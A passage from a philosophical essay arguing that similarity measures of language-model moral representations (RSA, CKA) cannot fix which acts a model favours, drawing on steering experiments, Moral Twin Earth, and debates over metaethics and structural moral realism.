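| Reblitz-Richardson | Angles between the directions for moral subjects | Distances between particular acts |
| Li and colleagues | Angles between virtues and vices, and the order of similarities between acts | Which of two opposed categories the model favours |
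| *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* | Positions on an axis of emotion | Moral differences between equally unpleasant things |

### Reversing the signs

The fourth row points to a limit that better data can't remove. Suppose a network represents each of four acts by a single number, and we compare it with two altered copies.

| | Original | Signs reversed | Ten added |
|---|---|---|---|
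| Torture | −3 | 3 | 7 |
| Theft | −2 | 2 | 8 |
| Gift | 2 | −2 | 12 |
| Rescue | 3 | −3 | 13 |
| Distance, torture to theft | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance, gift to rescue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance, theft to gift | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Distance, torture to gift | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Distance, theft to rescue | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Distance, torture to rescue | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose positive numbers stand for approval. The original network then assigns positive numbers to gifts and rescues, the reversed one to theft and torture, and the third to everything. All three have the same geometry, so CKA, RSA and the orthogonal Procrustes distance would score them as identical.

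Here we know which act each number belongs to, whereas in the permutation problem for moral functionalism we couldn't tell which moral term was which. We can infer from the distances that torture belongs with theft and a gift with a rescue, but not which pair the network represents as good. Adding a neutral act at 0, such as tying a shoelace, would show where the middle is but not which side is good.

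Including the words "good" and "bad" among the inputs would not settle whether the network favours rescues. If "good" lies at 4 in the original network, next to the rescue, reversing the signs moves it to −4, where it is still next to the rescue. The distances show that the network associates rescues with the word "good". To conclude that it favours rescues, we also have to assume that it favours what it associates with that word. That assumption is safe for most English speakers because we have seen how they use the word. But a community that used "good" for whatever it tried to prevent could have the same distances.

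Looking at individual units doesn't help either. A measure that matches units one to one would detect that a unit that was positive for rescues is now positive for torture, but not whether this changes what the network recommends. Suppose the next layer multiplies the unit's value by 1 and recommends an act if the result is positive. If we reverse the signs and leave the multiplier alone, the network recommends torture. If we also change the multiplier to −1, the network recommends the same acts as before, and the reversal is only a change of notation. We can tell these cases apart only by following the value through to what the network does.

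The same ambiguity affects real measurements. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, gave a model 175 statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and found the axis along which its activations varied most. Positions along this axis correlated at 0.89 with the model's choice to support or oppose each statement. But this method doesn't determine which end of the axis is positive, so Lu and colleagues used the model's "support" answers to decide. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes a similar "sign ambiguity" in methods that look for a direction of truth without labelled examples. That paper's remedy is to test the direction on some labelled statements and flip it if it does worse than chance.

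Even a direction derived from labelled examples may not keep its sign. In Llama-3.1-8B before instruction tuning, Yu and colleagues found that posts about a moral concern fell on the wrong side of the baseline in 33 per cent of layers, compared with 4 per cent after further training.

Li and colleagues compare models with people by RSA, which cannot distinguish a set of moral judgements from its reverse. They describe each human judgement by ten numbers, one for each virtue and vice, and use the distances between these lists. If we exchanged every virtue with its opposing vice, so that the crowd praised cruelty and condemned kindness, all these distances would stay the same, and so would every model's score.

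### What geometry leaves to behaviour

Geometry bears on only two of the three kinds of clause in Jackson and Pettit's moral functionalism. Whether "torture" lies near "wrong" is relevant to the input clauses, and the angle between care and harm is at least loosely relevant to the internal-role clauses. We have to observe the system's behaviour or intervene on the system to test the output clauses.

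Li and colleagues trained four models and found that a model's moral verdicts can improve without its geometry becoming noticeably more like the human one. They used a standard method, direct preference optimisation, to teach the models to prefer the crowd's moral verdicts to incorrect ones. Accuracy on new verdicts soon reached about 0.69 to 0.78, but RSA scores with human judgements stayed almost exactly the same, at about 0.05 or 0.06. A second method, which trained the similarities between acts directly, raised the RSA scores to between 0.24 and 0.28 but changed the verdicts much less.

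A constant RSA score shows only that the models' geometry got no closer to people's, since the geometry could have changed in ways that left the score the same. A researcher who looked only at these scores would still have missed a large improvement in the models' moral answers.

Interventions provide a more direct link. Yu and colleagues found that adding a foundation's direction to a model's activations increased the weight the model gave that foundation on a moral questionnaire, and subtracting it reduced that weight. The response was close to linear in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. This fixes the direction's sign, at least for questionnaires. But a questionnaire is a limited test of behaviour, since a person who scores highly on loyalty may still betray a friend.

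An intervention can also show that an axis isn't specific to morality. Lu and colleagues' axis for value judgements had a correlation of 0.995 with one they derived from true and false statements about the order of letters in the alphabet. Pushing the activations along the axis changed the model's answers about facts as well as values. The axis appears to track whether the model assents to a statement, so it would be a mistake to treat agreement on such an axis as agreement about morality in particular.

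### Moral Twin Earth

Suppose we have settled the signs, and two systems have similar moral geometries and both favour rescues. A thought experiment by Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons suggests that the two systems could still mean different things by "wrong".

They adapted it from Putnam, who imagined a planet like ours where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. The word "water" there refers to XYZ. If someone from that planet told us that water is not H₂O, we would not really be disagreeing, because we would be talking about different things.

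Moral Twin Earth is also like our planet, except in what guides people's use of moral words. Let us suppose that people's use of "wrong" ultimately depends on whether an act reduces total happiness on Earth, and on whether it violates a duty on Moral Twin Earth. Both peoples care a great deal about avoiding what they call wrong, and they agree about most cases. But they come to different conclusions about whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people.

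Some naturalists hold that a moral term refers to whatever property regulates its use. On this view, the Earthling's "wrong" and the visitor's "wrong" refer to different properties, so they could both be speaking the truth when the Earthling says that pushing the man isn't wrong and the visitor says that it is. Horgan and Timmons think this is absurd, because the two obviously disagree. In 2009 they directed the argument mainly at moral functionalism. If each people's folk morality defines its own moral terms, and the two folk moralities differ, the terms again refer to different properties.

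We can give each planet a simple geometry and ask what a comparison would show.

| Act | Earth | Moral Twin Earth | Earth with signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture | −3 | −3 | 3 |
| Theft | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Pushing the man | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Gift | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Rescue | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Correlation of distances with Earth | | 0.75 | 1 |

Moral Twin Earth agrees with Earth about four of five acts and scores 0.75, while the reversed planet disagrees about all five and scores 1. A high score therefore does not measure moral agreement unless we have determined the signs by other means.

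A shared geometry also doesn't show that the terms have the same meaning. If we leave out the man on the bridge, the two planets have the same numbers, but by hypothesis different properties still regulate their words. Similarly, in the experiments with marked photographs, networks with nearly the same geometry relied on different features. Testing more acts would help, because what promotes happiness sometimes conflicts with duty. But different numbers wouldn't show that the meanings differ, since two people who mean the same thing by "wrong" can disagree about trolleys.

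Elliott and Isserow, in *Moral Kombat*, defend the functionalist by denying that disagreement requires shared meaning. On their account, two people disagree if they have incompatible beliefs about some question, whatever words they use. In one of their examples, a visitor says that it is fine to torture conscious beings for fun, but in the visitor's language "conscious" means "able to speak". The listener misunderstands the visitor, but they still disagree, because the visitor thinks it is permissible to torture speaking creatures for fun and the listener doesn't.

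Elliott and Isserow treat Moral Twin Earth in a similar way. Suppose an Earthling says that giving to charity is obligatory and a visitor says that it is not, and each statement is true in the speaker's own language. The Earthling will usually also believe that there are especially weighty reasons to give to charity, apart from self-interest, and the visitor will usually deny this. The two speakers can state this question without using either planet's moral terms, and they can't both be right about it. Elliott and Isserow infer that the speakers probably have a moral disagreement as well.

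This is a good answer to the charge that functionalists must treat the dispute as merely verbal. But it depends on both peoples meaning the same thing by "reason" and "ought, all things considered", and someone could try to construct a Twin Earth case for those expressions too. It also doesn't settle whose moral term matters when we are deciding what to do.

Other naturalists reply that both planets' words track a single more general property, such as meeting human needs. That would give the words a common reference. But if both planets' codes meet those needs equally well, as Stamatiadis-Bréhier suspects, it wouldn't settle the dispute about the bridge.

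If Elliott and Isserow are right, we should look for disagreement in what each system treats as a weighty reason, rather than in its moral geometry. What a system treats as weighty depends on how its verdicts affect its other judgements and its choices.

### How the metaethical positions would explain it

If researchers found that models from different companies, with different architectures and training languages, arranged hundreds of acts in nearly the same way and favoured the same ones, the finding would be consistent with each of the main metaethical positions.

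Naturalist realists have the simplest explanation of a shared moral geometry. If wrongness has to do with suffering, for example, then people notice suffering and write about it, and models learn the resulting pattern in the text. Such a naturalist might also expect the geometry to match the facts about suffering where those facts differ from common opinion. None of these studies tests that prediction, because they compare models mainly with human opinion.

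The pattern is harder for a non-naturalist to explain, because non-natural properties are not usually supposed to cause anything, so they can't have influenced what people wrote. But numbers don't cause anything either, and models can learn arithmetic from text because people worked it out first. A non-naturalist could similarly say that people came to know moral truths by reflection and wrote them down. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since we can check a model's arithmetic by counting or by proof, and philosophers have no comparable check for intuitions about trolley problems.

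An expressivist can say that a model that learns moral language learns which attitudes go together. Expressivists may even welcome the sign-reversal example, because the geometry groups acts but doesn't include being for or against them. The example doesn't support expressivism over realism, however, because distances between temperatures also don't show which end is hot, though temperature is a physical quantity.

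Error theorists can point out that false claims may also have an orderly structure. Astrologers class Aries, Leo and Sagittarius as fire signs, so a model trained on enough horoscopes will presumably represent them close together. That is no evidence that people born under these signs share a fiery temperament. Error theorists can likewise argue that if models represent torture and theft close together, this doesn't show that either is wrong. They can add that people had good practical reasons to develop a morality even if none of it is true.

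A relativist would have expected more variation in moral geometry, since societies have different standards. Agreement among present models poses little problem for relativism, because their training data overlap. Schramowski and colleagues point out that BERT learned mostly from English books and the English Wikipedia, and so may reflect the norms of English-speaking cultures. If models trained separately on the writings of societies with little contact had the same moral geometry, the relativist would have less reason to emphasise diversity. Relativism would still be consistent with that result, because moral claims could be true only relative to a society's standards even if every society happened to have similar ones.

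A shared moral geometry would therefore be evidence about how much people's moral opinions differ, which is relevant to several of these positions, but it would not show which position is correct. The positions differ on what, if anything, makes moral claims true, and the same pattern of claims is compatible with every answer.

### Would structural moral realism add anything?

A structural moral realist would go further and say that some of the shared relations are moral facts. On this view, torture really is worse than theft, and a rescue really is more like a gift than like a theft, whatever goodness turns out to be. The comparison of torture with theft goes beyond geometry because "worse than" has a direction, which distance lacks.

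The view has some merit. Utilitarians, Kantians and people who believe that morality comes from God give incompatible accounts of what makes torture wrong, but they agree that it is worse than petty theft. We are surely more confident of the comparison than of any of the accounts. It also seems sensible to keep the comparison if the account fails, as physicists kept Fresnel's ratios after they gave up the ether. We might even use the structure to correct moral opinions. If a model trained only on texts by defenders of slavery placed the capture of slaves very close to kidnapping in every respect except the defenders' approval, the geometry would show that their approval didn't fit the rest of what they believed.

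The case against the view is a version of Newman's objection. The structural claim is that some relation orders acts in the observed pattern, but we already know of one that does: "most people condemn this act more strongly than that one". It has the right structure because the models learned the pattern from what people wrote. Error theorists and expressivists both accept that this relation exists, so they can accept the structural claim, which is therefore not a form of moral realism. Even the slavery example requires only that the writers' opinions conflicted with one another.

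A structural moral realist could try to give the claim more content by adding that moral properties have effects. If an institution's injustice helps cause rebellions, as Zhong and others believe, then injustice exists apart from people's opinions, and those opinions may get it right or wrong. The pattern in the text would then be evidence about its cause, as tree rings are evidence about rain.

Sinhababu's *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* shows why this premise needs care. In its thought experiment, you wake up on an alien planet after a crash, and a nurse explains that you come from one of two planets. On one, total happiness regulates the use of moral words, and on the other, respect for persons does. She asks you about the footbridge trolley case, and you say that pushing the man would be wrong. She then tells you that you come from the happiness planet and that the crash has probably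 impaired your moral judgement.

Sinhababu thinks that learning what has regulated our use of "right" wouldn't settle whether pushing the man off the footbridge is right. Yet if you learned that XYZ had always regulated your community's use of "water", you would accept that water is XYZ. If we discovered that prejudice about sex, class and race had been the strongest influence on moral words throughout history, we would not conclude that prejudice is right.

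These cases target theories on which causes and other features of the environment help determine what moral words mean, and a structural realist needn't hold such a theory. One can believe that injustice causes rebellions without believing that "injustice" refers to whatever causes people to say the word. But the cases do show that finding the cause of a shared geometry would not be enough. We would also need a reason to regard that cause as moral and to think it deserves our respect. The second case is relevant to models because their training texts include a great deal of prejudice.

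The other possible premise is that some relations are privileged, or natural in Lewis's sense. If "morally worse than" is such a relation and "more widely condemned than" is not, the structural claim is no longer about opinion, and it could be false even if everyone agreed. This premise does make the view a form of realism. But no measurement of a model could support it, since the distances would be the same whichever of the two relations had produced them. It also faces the worry from the previous section that naturalness is an odd reason to let a relation guide our choices.

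With the causal premise, structural moral realism is close to a cautious naturalism that leaves open, for now, which natural properties matter. With the premise about privileged relations, a naturalist or a non-naturalist could accept it. In either case, its distinctive advice is to trust moral comparisons more than theories of what goodness is, though many philosophers who reject the label already do this when they test a theory against cases. Without either premise, the view describes patterns in human moral opinion. Those patterns are worth knowing about, but an error theorist could accept the same description.
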